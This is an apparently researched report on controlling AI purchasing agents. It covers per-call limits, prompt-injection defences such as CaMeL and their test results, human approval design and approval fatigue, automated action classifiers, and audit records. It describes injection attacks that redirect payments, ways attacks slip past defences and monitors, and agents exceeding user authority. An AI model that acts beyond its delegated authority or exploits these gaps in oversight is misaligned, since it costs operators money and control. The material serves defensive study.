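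A rule that does work may expose people to tracking. Suppose someone's agent buys blood-sugar test strips from a pharmacy and later requests a life insurance quote. If it gives both companies the same identifier, they could link the two visits. The agent could use a different identifier for each company, as OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already allows for human users. But then the companies couldn't easily warn each other about an agent that commits fraud. A registrar could record which identifiers belong to the same agent and disclose this only in a dispute, but it would then hold a sensitive list.

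Identification also makes discrimination easier. A shop that can recognise agents could charge them more, or block those that compare its prices with competitors'. It might also admit only agents from a few large providers, whose signatures it already knows how to check. This may be a sensible defence against fraud, but it would shut out a small provider's customers however well their agents behaved. These risks are a reason not to require a permanent, universal identifier just to read a public page, but they don't make identification a bad idea for payments, where buyers usually have to identify themselves anyway.

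A proven identity also doesn't show that anyone intended the action. If the hospital's model orders 4,000 boxes of gloves when the department needs 40, the supplier may correctly verify the agent, the buyer and the scope, and ship all 4,000, even though nobody has hacked the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the word "uninstructed" for an action like this, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. Identity still helps afterwards, because the supplier knows whom to call and the hospital knows which credential to revoke.

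Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A statement written by the model is weak evidence, since a model that has mistaken 40 for 4,000 will probably put 4,000 in its statement too. A limit the buyer set before the agent started is better evidence, because the model's mistake can't have affected it. If the buyer had authorised up to 60 boxes, the supplier could refuse the order for 4,000, but it would still accept an order for 40 boxes in the wrong size.

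## Limits checked at every call

A limit of 60 boxes protects the hospital only if some software compares each order with it. The scope on an access token is rarely that detailed. An agent with permission to make payments can usually pay anyone, any amount, any number of times. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, while text from an attacker directs the agent to send the $100 to a different account. The tool and the amount match the user's request, so a check on those alone would let the payment through.

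A per-call check usually runs in the operator's software and can also cover the call's recipient. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026), the check can allow the call, rewrite it or block it. To rewrite a call, the software might remove confidential text, reduce a number to the permitted range, or turn the call into a request for human approval.

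Reducing a number to fit a limit is risky. If the model orders 4,000 boxes when the hospital needs 40, and the software cuts the order to 60, the hospital still gets 20 too many, and the model may continue as if 4,000 were coming. Blocking the order and returning the reason is usually better. Rewriting works best where the software already has the right value, such as the hospital's own delivery address.

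### The subset rule

Paduraru and colleagues express the condition for allowing a call as a rule about sets. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

Allow(a, i) = 1 if and only if cap(a) ⊆ Kᵢ

Here a is the proposed action and i is the agent that proposes it. The set cap(a) contains the capabilities the action needs, and Kᵢ contains those the agent has, including the services it may call, the permitted range for each value and the permitted rate. The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so the agent must have every capability the action needs. Allow equals 1 if the action may go ahead and 0 otherwise.

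Suppose the hospital's agent may place orders, buy from suppliers A and B, and spend up to €5,000 at a time. A €200 order for gloves from supplier A needs three capabilities, and the agent has all three. The same order from supplier C needs a capability the agent lacks, so the software blocks it. The hospital didn't have to think of supplier C in advance, as it would have with a list of forbidden suppliers.

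Paduraru and colleagues haven't yet published test results for their framework. The rule is a version of least privilege, the long-established principle that a program should have no more access than its job requires.

An action can pass this rule and still be a bad idea. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that a refund below the agent's limit might need the customer's consent, or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. They propose checking each action against three sets of rules: the authority delegated to the agent, the owner's instructions on how to use it, and the website's own description of what the action does. Each check results in a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. A manager can approve an action marked for review, but can't authorise one that the delegated authority excludes.

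### Limits on values, recipients, rates and totals

In *ToolFence*, a language model writes the permissions for each task before the agent starts work. This model is given only the user's request and a trusted list of tools, so an attacker's web page can't influence it. For a payment, it can fix the recipient and amount at the values in the request, or require the recipient to come from a named source, such as a particular bill, and it can leave harmless values unrestricted. It also limits how many times the agent may use the permission, so an identical second payment fails.

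Ordinary software then compares every call with these permissions, without using a model. This stops the attacker in the $100 bill example, because the account number came from the wrong place, but it wouldn't stop someone who had forged the bill.

Some tasks need a step that nobody foresaw. Li and colleagues mention a website that emails the user a code with an instruction to type it into a confirmation page. The agent has to follow that instruction to finish the task, although it comes from outside. Their system therefore lets a separate model review missing permissions and add them. This makes the system more useful, but decisions about permissions again depend partly on a model's judgment.

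A limit on one order needs only the values in that order. Limits on rates and totals also need a record of earlier orders, and they matter most when an agent repeats itself. Suppose the hospital raises its approval threshold from €1,000 to €5,000 to save its buyers' time. Orders of €4,999 now go through without approval. A model that learns its €9,000 order is over the limit might split it in two, and a faulty agent might place the same order all night. At one order a minute for eight hours, it would spend

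480 × €4,999 = €2,399,520

without ever breaking the rule.

The hospital can prevent this by capping the total value of unapproved orders at €60,000 a day. The software would then allow twelve orders of €4,999, which come to €59,988, and block the thirteenth. On a normal day the 190 small orders come to €38,000, which leaves €22,000 under the cap. If the fault began after the agent had placed those orders, the agent could place only four more of €4,999.

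If the fault occurred early in the morning, the twelve mistaken orders would leave €12 for the rest of the day, and the hospital would need approval to order necessary supplies. The software should alert a buyer well before the total reaches the cap. The hospital could also set aside part of the cap for essential supplies.

How the software counts spending also matters. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could place twelve orders just before midnight and twelve just after, spending €119,976 within minutes. A total over the past 24 hours avoids that. If two calls arrive at the same moment, the software might also check both against the same remaining €5,000 and let both through. *ToolFence* prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the allowance in a single step, before it sends the call. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the allowance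 stays reserved until someone finds out.

### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who has no access to that file names it as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills because it has no way to distinguish its own permissions from the user's.

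Prompt injection works the same way. The person who wrote a web page has no account with the hospital's supplier, but the agent reading the page does. If the model treats the page's text as an instruction, that person can spend the hospital's money without stealing a password. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. On that view, better models would help, but the software that authorises a call should also take into account the source of the text that prompted it.

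Developers have tried training models to ignore such text and filtering it out before the model sees it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defences generally depend on behaviour a model has learned, and so offer no firm guarantee. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection. They warn against reading much into this result, because in larger tests, attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every frontier model they tried.

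### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, assumes that a model may fall for an injected instruction and limits what happens if it does. It uses two models, or two separate copies of one model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. If a buyer asked for 40 boxes of gloves from the cheaper of two suppliers, it would work roughly like this:

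1. The privileged model reads the buyer's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches both suppliers' pages, gets a price from each, compares the prices and orders 40 boxes from the cheaper supplier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the pages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads each page and returns a price. It has no tools.
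4. The interpreter stores each price with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. It also keeps track of which later values depend on that price.
5. Before the order goes out, a policy inspects the values and their tags and allows or denies the call. The policy is a short piece of code with no model in it.

If one page contains an instruction to buy 4,000 boxes, the quarantined model may be misled, but it can't place an order, and the program has already set the quantity at 40. The page can still win the order by listing a false low price. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because outside text determines which of two existing paths the program takes.

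The tags protect against a different attack. Suppose the program takes an email address from a web page and sends the hospital's price list to it. Every step follows the plan, but an attacker may have supplied the address. A policy can block the email if the recipient isn't one of the list's permitted readers.

This protection makes the system less flexible. The privileged model has to write the program before any of the data is read, so it can't revise the program in response to an unexpected result. It also needs a description, in advance, of the form each tool's results will take. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

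### Tests in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still works when agents pass tasks to one another. They took AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks, and divided each set of tools among several agents under a coordinator. They then ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no added defence and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used CaMeL. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL. The researchers set no policies for these runs, so the results reflect only CaMeL's separation of planning from outside text.

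The attacks that still succeeded all worked the same way. An agent stored outside text safely as data, then pasted it into its instructions to the next agent. The next agent's privileged model treated those instructions as a user's request and planned accordingly. The hospital's purchasing agent could make this mistake with a quote that it passes to its ordering agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group if agents can freely pass on the results of their tools. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's result. With this change, no attacks succeeded.

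Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, using Alibaba's Qwen3-max model on the original AgentDojo tasks. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) tested a related design, in which an isolated planner works out the valid actions from the user's instructions alone.

| Design and test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% and 0.2% | Task success down 21.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark |
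| CaMeL, Li and colleagues | 21.2% and 0% | Task success down from 66.3% to 43.1% |
| *ToolFence*, Li and colleagues | 21.2% and 0% | Task success down from 66.3% to 64.3% |
| *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng | 72.8% and 0% | False positive rate of 1.49% |

The rows come from different tests, so only the two from Li and colleagues, who developed one of the two systems, are directly comparable. Ilia Shumailov, who worked on the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, also helped to develop CaMeL. Even so, both tests of CaMeL found that it prevented nearly all the attacks but considerably reduced the number of tasks completed. Li and colleagues also found that running times were 12.95 times as long with CaMeL and 1.63 times as long with *ToolFence*. The reduction in completed tasks may shrink as models improve. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL reduced task success by 13.4 points for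 the two strongest models, compared with 21.6 for all five.

Designers can relax the separation to get some of that work back. *IPIGuard*, for example, plans its tool calls in advance but can make limited additions to the plan while running. In *AttriGuard*'s (2026) tests with Gemini 2.5, it completed 73.91% of harmless tasks, more than the 57.61% completed with no defence, but some attacks got through.

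A result of 0% also depends on the attacks in the test. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all benchmarks use fixed attack texts generated by simple rules, and that attackers who refine their text against a particular defence can do much better. This is a greater worry for defences in which a model judges each text than for CaMeL, whose quarantined model has no tools however an attacker words the page.

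Longer tasks are harder to protect. Li and colleagues also used attacks spread over several legitimate-looking steps. Of these, 76.3% succeeded with no defence, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with *ToolFence*.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports the least encouraging results. It tested CaMeL and Progent, another system for restricting an agent's privileges, in versions adapted to work at the level of the shell, the command line through which an agent can run other programs. Neither version reduced successful attacks by an amount distinguishable from chance. The Progent version also cut useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models for which there were figures. The results apply only to these adaptations, but they suggest that a design may not work as well in a setting its developers didn't build it for.

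### Before the Tool Call

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) applies per-call checks to any agent, whether or not it plans in advance. It proposes an Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists an agent's permissions and limits. The example passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, and 60 calls a minute. Before each tool call, the software that runs the agent pauses and sends the details of the call to a policy engine, a program that compares them with the passport and a set of written rules. The engine returns a decision and a signed record of it. If the engine is unavailable, the call fails.

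The decision takes a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting network time. That delay is negligible for a purchasing agent. A version that runs on the operator's own machine takes 174 milliseconds.

To test the design, Uchibeke's company invited the public to try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, for a $5,000 prize. The test produced 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions. At the easiest level, where the rules allowed almost anything, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, and the model itself refused about a quarter. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

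The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because at the hardest level the agent had no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so the engine would have refused an honest transfer too. The result shows that nobody found a way around the engine, but it doesn't show that a policy loose enough for real customers would do as well. More useful evidence comes from sessions in which people convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent. The model output the call, and the engine blocked it because the amount was too high or the recipient wasn't on the list. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system. He acknowledges that participants chose their own levels, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

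The first version judges each call separately, so a series of small transfers can add up to more than the operator intended. A draft of the next version adds running totals. The design includes a third outcome, in which a call waits for a person's approval, but the company's software doesn't implement it yet, so the hospital would have to build its own approval step for orders above €5,000. The limits also depend on the agent's software consulting the engine, which an attacker who controlled that software could prevent.

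### Requiring outside evidence

An order for gloves can be within the spending limit even if the hospital doesn't need any. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent sources confirm the facts that justify an action when nobody can undo it. The paper takes this idea from existing institutions. Before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, for example, separate authorities confirm the patient's record, the absence of dangerous interactions and the doctor's licence.

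An AI agent that wanted to prescribe such a drug would first declare its intention to a central hub. The hub would issue a random identifier for that one prescription and list the evidence required. The agent would then collect three attestations (signed statements of fact) from the patient records system, a drug-interaction service and the licensing authority. Each would carry the identifier and an expiry time. The hub would check the signatures, confirm that every attestation belonged to this prescription and was still valid, and apply a fixed rule to the facts. It would issue the prescription, or give the agent a narrow permission to do so, only if these checks passed. The agent couldn't forge the attestations, since it wouldn't hold the signing keys, and it couldn't reuse another patient's attestations.

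The same approach could catch the order for 4,000 boxes of gloves. The stock database might supply the figure for the hospital's usage, ten boxes a day, and the rule might block any order for more than 60 days' supply. Neither number would change if the model mixed up 40 and 4,000.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept, but he doesn't report how it performs in use. A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. Facts can also change between the attestation and the action, though a short expiry time reduces that risk. Three signatures are no better than one if all the sources rely on the same faulty database. Collecting the evidence takes time, so the method suits a few serious actions better than 190 small orders a day.

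### What the checks miss

Permitted calls can combine into something harmful. The hospital's agent is allowed to read a supplier's confidential quote and to email other suppliers, so a check that looks at each call alone would let it send the quote to a competitor. CaMeL's tags can prevent this because they follow the quote from one step to the next. They are less help when the harm comes from something the agent fails to do. For example, the agent might cancel an order for gloves because a better offer has appeared, then finish without placing a new one. It was allowed to cancel the order, and there is no later call to block.

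Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* turns the program written by CaMeL's privileged model into a map of every path it could take, then tests those paths against rules such as "every cancelled order must have a replacement". If a path breaks a rule, the model gets a description of it and can repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the test may reject some safe programs. The test also requires a complete plan, so it doesn't work for an agent that decides each step as it goes. Even a complete plan doesn't reveal a harmful goal that someone has split across separate tasks, a limitation Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges in his own model.

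The rules may be wrong. If someone at the hospital types €600,000 instead of €60,000, the software will enforce the wrong cap, and the agent could place 120 orders of €4,999. Rules also go out of date as prices and suppliers change. In systems such as *ToolFence*, a model writes the permissions for each task, so if it misreads 40 as 4,000 when writing them, the check will allow an order for 4,000. A cap set by a person, separately from the task, would still limit the damage.

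General-purpose tools are the hardest to check, because a click specifies only a position on the screen, and a program the agent writes may do different things depending on the files it finds. Operators can run such tools in a sandbox and restrict which sites and files they reach, but these restrictions are coarse. In an example from Uchibeke, a sandbox allows a $500 charge by an agent with a $100 limit because the payment service is on the list of permitted sites.

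A check on a browser can instead examine the requests that the browser sends to a website. Uchibeke describes a system called *ceLLMate*, which uses a map of each site to translate those requests into actions and blocks any that the operator hasn't allowed. In a small test, it stopped all 12 simulated attacks and increased the delay by 7–15%. The check depends on an accurate map, which can go out of date when the supplier redesigns its website. If the supplier offers an API, the hospital will usually find it easier to use that and take the browser away.

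## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Software can check that an order is within set limits, but it often can't tell whether the hospital needs the goods. A buyer who knows the wards usually can. The hospital could have a buyer approve every order, approve only the most serious ones, or watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop" and one who monitors and handles exceptions as "on the loop". Someone "over the loop" only sets objectives and reviews overall results, and so may discover harm to individuals late.

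One product can combine these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks.

Watching an agent works best when it is slow enough for someone to stop it. A buyer could interrupt an agent halfway through a long web form, but an order through the API may go out before she has read it. Asking for approval only after an irreversible action is notification rather than control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). But the hospital can cancel small glove orders for free until the four o'clock dispatch, so a buyer could look through the day's list at half past three and cancel anything odd.

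A purchase through a browser might take 30 clicks, which is too many for a person to approve one by one. Long tasks like this need a rule for when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But the model minimises time rather than harm, so the hospital should require approval before payment wherever the model puts the other checks.

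While a large order waits for approval, the agent can continue work that doesn't depend on it, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends. If one unanswered request stopped all purchasing, staff would soon want to remove the approval step.

### The review load

Suppose a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing all 200 daily orders would take ten hours, which is longer than one buyer's working day. Reviewing only the ten large orders would take 30 minutes and cover about two thirds of the spending.

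Reviewers also miss things. The number of bad orders that get through is

all bad orders − (bad orders reviewed × detection rate),

where the detection rate is the share of bad orders that the reviewer refuses. Assume that 2% of both small and large orders are bad, and that a bad order wastes its full price. Over 50 working days, the hospital places 10,000 orders, of which 190 small ones and 10 large ones are bad. Together the bad orders cost €118,000.

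| Policy | Detection rate | Review time | Bad orders that get through | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | None | None | 200 | €118,000 |
| Review everything for three minutes | 90% | 500 hours | 20 | €11,800 |
| Review everything for 20 seconds | 20% | 56 hours | 160 | €94,400 |
| Review large orders for three minutes | 90% | 25 hours | 191 | €46,000 |

The detection rates are assumptions too. On these figures, reviewing only the large orders lets through more bad orders than a hurried review of everything, but the hospital loses about half as much money. Careful review of everything does best, but it takes 475 extra hours to save another €34,200, or €72 an hour, and buyers must stay careful all day. If their detection rate fell below 61%, the hospital would save more by reviewing only the large orders carefully.

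Approval by rank has no such advantage if the buyer reviews the large orders just as carelessly. At a detection rate of 20%, reviewing only the large orders would save €16,000, compared with €23,600 for reviewing every order. Price is also only one of the ranking criteria, so a €200 order for a drug that patients need tomorrow may require a person's approval as much as an €8,000 order for bed linen.

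### What a reviewer needs to see

A prompt that reads "Allow place_order?" gives a buyer almost no information about the order. To judge the mistaken glove order, she needs to see exactly what would be bought, including the quantity of 4,000 boxes, the supplier's name and the price. She also needs to see that the gloves would last 400 days at ten boxes a day, that the hospital can't cancel the order for free after four o'clock, and why the order was proposed, such as the stock figure that led to it. She should be able to reduce the quantity or choose another supplier as well as refuse, and she needs enough time to review the order and make these changes.

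The reason given for an action should come from the hospital's records where possible, since the model's own account may repeat its mistake. People may also skip long explanations. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or stop reading the reasoning that agents display because it takes too much time or attention.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the user has forbidden sending the invoices.

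The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
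| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. With only 20 people per display, the further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The volunteers saw a bad order half the time, so a buyer who rarely sees one may do worse.

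The statement of the effect also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues base it on a record of the agent's actual calls, not on the agent's own account. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations, so it would sometimes falsely reassure the reviewer. They also tie each approval to the exact values reviewed. If the buyer approves 40 boxes and the agent then changes the order to 60, the agent has to ask again.

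### Over-trust and approval fatigue

People can check an agent's work, miss a mistake and still feel sure of the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent produced code with a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

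Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers notice more. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. At the hospital, a valid supplier and a price within the limit could reassure a buyer in the same way as the passed tests could reassure a reviewer.

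Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. For a large order, the hospital could ask the buyer to write down the quantity she expects before she sees the agent's figure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend having people commit to an answer first in this way, so that they don't anchor on the system's.

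The effort it takes to refuse an action also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If buyers at the hospital must fill in a form to refuse an order but can approve it with one click, the hospital is encouraging them to approve.

The best figures on approval fatigue come from a vendor, Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because people are more likely to disagree with an approach than with a routine command.

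Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a buyer spending her department's budget. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts. But if the pattern holds for orders, a buyer who reviewed all 200 would reach 50 prompts a quarter of the way through. Even the early rate of 17% is far below the 90% assumed for the hospital, so a shorter queue won't be enough if the prompts are poor.

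### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer of its actions manually but interrupt it more often. New users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. On the public API, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks have some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, as is the study's 80% figure for safeguards.

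One reading is that people lose control as they grow comfortable with AI agents. They approve fewer actions, and they are less involved in the complex work where mistakes may be hardest to see. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Even experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns.

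Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users have changed how they oversee Claude. A new user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong. Claude also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

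The figures are consistent with a change of method, but they don't show that the new method catches dangerous actions. People interrupted Claude for many reasons, including to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be due to users changing that setting. Unlike programmers, who can test code before relying on it, the hospital can't test an €8,000 order first. The hospital's own figures support Anthropic's objection to having people approve every action, but they give no reason to stop having people approve the large orders.

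### Automated reviewers

Some programming agents now send fewer requests to people and more to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which works this way, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Ordinary rules first allow edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading a file. The classifier then compares each remaining action with what the user asked for. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

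*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. When the classifier blocks an action, the system sends the agent the reason instead of immediately interrupting the user, and the agent can often find a safer way to proceed. All the results in this table come from the vendors themselves.

| What the vendor measured | Result |
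|---|---|
| Auto mode on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's authority | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode on the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Cursor's Auto-review in use | Blocked about 4% of the actions it reviewed; about 7% of chats had an interruption |

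The sample behind the 17% is small, but it consists of real cases of an agent overreaching. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions their classifier misses, so a low rate of interruptions could mean either that it is accurate or that it lets too many dangerous actions through.

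Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios. It missed many of them because file edits inside a project never reach the classifier. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to how often auto mode misses risky actions in ordinary use.

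A classifier could review the small orders that the hospital's buyers have no time to check. If it missed 17% of the bad orders, about 32 would get through in 50 days instead of 190. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the good ones, it would stop about 37 over the same period, or fewer than one a day. But these rates were measured on programming, and nobody has shown that they would hold for orders of gloves. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

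### Signs of a failing approval step

An approval step can stop catching mistakes even though a person still approves every order. Very short reviews are a warning sign, and so are few or no refusals over a long period. If a buyer approves ten large orders in 40 seconds, she can't have compared them with the stock figures. If she has approved all 500 large orders in 50 days, she has probably missed some bad ones, unless the agent makes far fewer mistakes than the 2% assumed earlier.

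Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for changes over time. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the orders become more complicated. A reviewer may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

None of these signs proves that the reviewer is missing bad orders, because she would also refuse few orders if the agent rarely made mistakes. The hospital could test her more directly by occasionally showing her a fake order for 4,000 boxes, which its software will never send, and recording whether she refuses it. If she catches 12 of 20 such orders, her detection rate is roughly 60%, and the hospital can use that figure in place of the assumed 90%.

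Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also advise against giving the job of approving actions to anyone who benefits from the approvals, such as a buyer whose bonus depends on how many orders she processes. They warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever is measured. If the hospital set a target for refusals, for example, a buyer could meet it by turning down orders that the wards need.

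## Recording, stopping and undoing actions

Suppose a buyer approves the order for 4,000 boxes of gloves. The hospital then has to find out how it happened, stop the agent before it makes the same mistake with bed linen, and undo what it can. All of this is much easier if the hospital was already keeping a good record when the order went out.

### What a useful record holds

An order number and a price are enough for the accounts, but they don't show why the hospital bought 400 days' supply of gloves. Someone who wasn't there should be able to follow the order from the original request to the supplier's reply.

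| What to record, with the time | Entry for the glove order | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the task, and within what limits | A named buyer; approval needed above €5,000 | Whether anyone asked for this |
| The agent, its model version and its tools | Purchasing agent, version number, place_order as defined that day | Whether the fault began with an update |
| What the agent had read | The stock report and a message from another agent | Whether bad data or a planted instruction led to the order |
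| The call with its exact values | 4,000 boxes from supplier A for €20,000 | What the agent tried to do |
| The check's decision and the rule behind it | Sent for approval, being above €5,000 | Whether a limit was missing or wrong |
| The approval | The buyer's name, what her screen displayed, 12 seconds | Whether she had a fair chance to notice |
| The result | The supplier's order number | Whether the order went through |

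Calls that the software blocked belong in the record too, since a run of refused orders may be the first sign of a fault.

Paduraru and colleagues propose storing each run as a sequence of steps, each labelled as a message, a tool call, a use of memory, a delegation or the end of the run. Each step is stored with the source of its information and the results of any tests on it. Staff can then look for the first step that broke a rule, which may come well before the bad order. For example, one agent may have asked for 4,000 gloves, meaning 40 boxes of 100, and the next agent may have read the figure as 4,000 boxes. If staff had only a record of the order, they would blame the wrong agent.

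Staff can use the same record to replay the steps, with the stored replies in place of the live services so that the replay doesn't buy the gloves again. The model might produce something different the second time, so the record has to include its original outputs.

A complete record would also collect patients' names and confidential quotes. Paduraru and colleagues suggest keeping only identifiers, redacted values and hashes (short fingerprints that change if the text changes). A hash can prove that a quote is unaltered, but nobody can recover the quote from it. The hospital should therefore store quantities, prices and suppliers in full.

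The program that carries out the calls should write the record, not the model. It should write one entry before sending an order and another when the reply arrives, so that a crash in between leaves a first entry without a second. The entries should go to a store where the agent's credentials don't allow it to change or delete anything. Once a day, the hospital can compare its record with each supplier's list of orders. If an order appears only on the supplier's list, it came through another channel, such as the signed-in browser, or from someone who has stolen the key.

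### Detecting abnormal actions

The simplest alarm counts orders. The agent normally places 200 a day, or about eight an hour, so an alarm set at 30 in any hour would rarely go off by mistake. If the agent started ordering once a minute, the alarm would go off within half an hour. If the agent places most of its orders in one batch each morning, the hospital needs a higher threshold for that hour.

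A count won't catch a single bad order. To catch one, the software can raise an alarm when the agent orders from a new supplier, requests delivery to an address outside the hospital, or opens a website it has never opened.

Other faults appear only in the sequence of steps. Paduraru and colleagues give the example of a rule that a call with outside effects must follow a verification within a set number of steps. The hospital could require a fresh stock reading shortly before each order. They also describe a test for an agent that is going round in circles. In its simplest form it adds up the work still to do:

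Φ = unfinished subtasks + pending approvals + active retries

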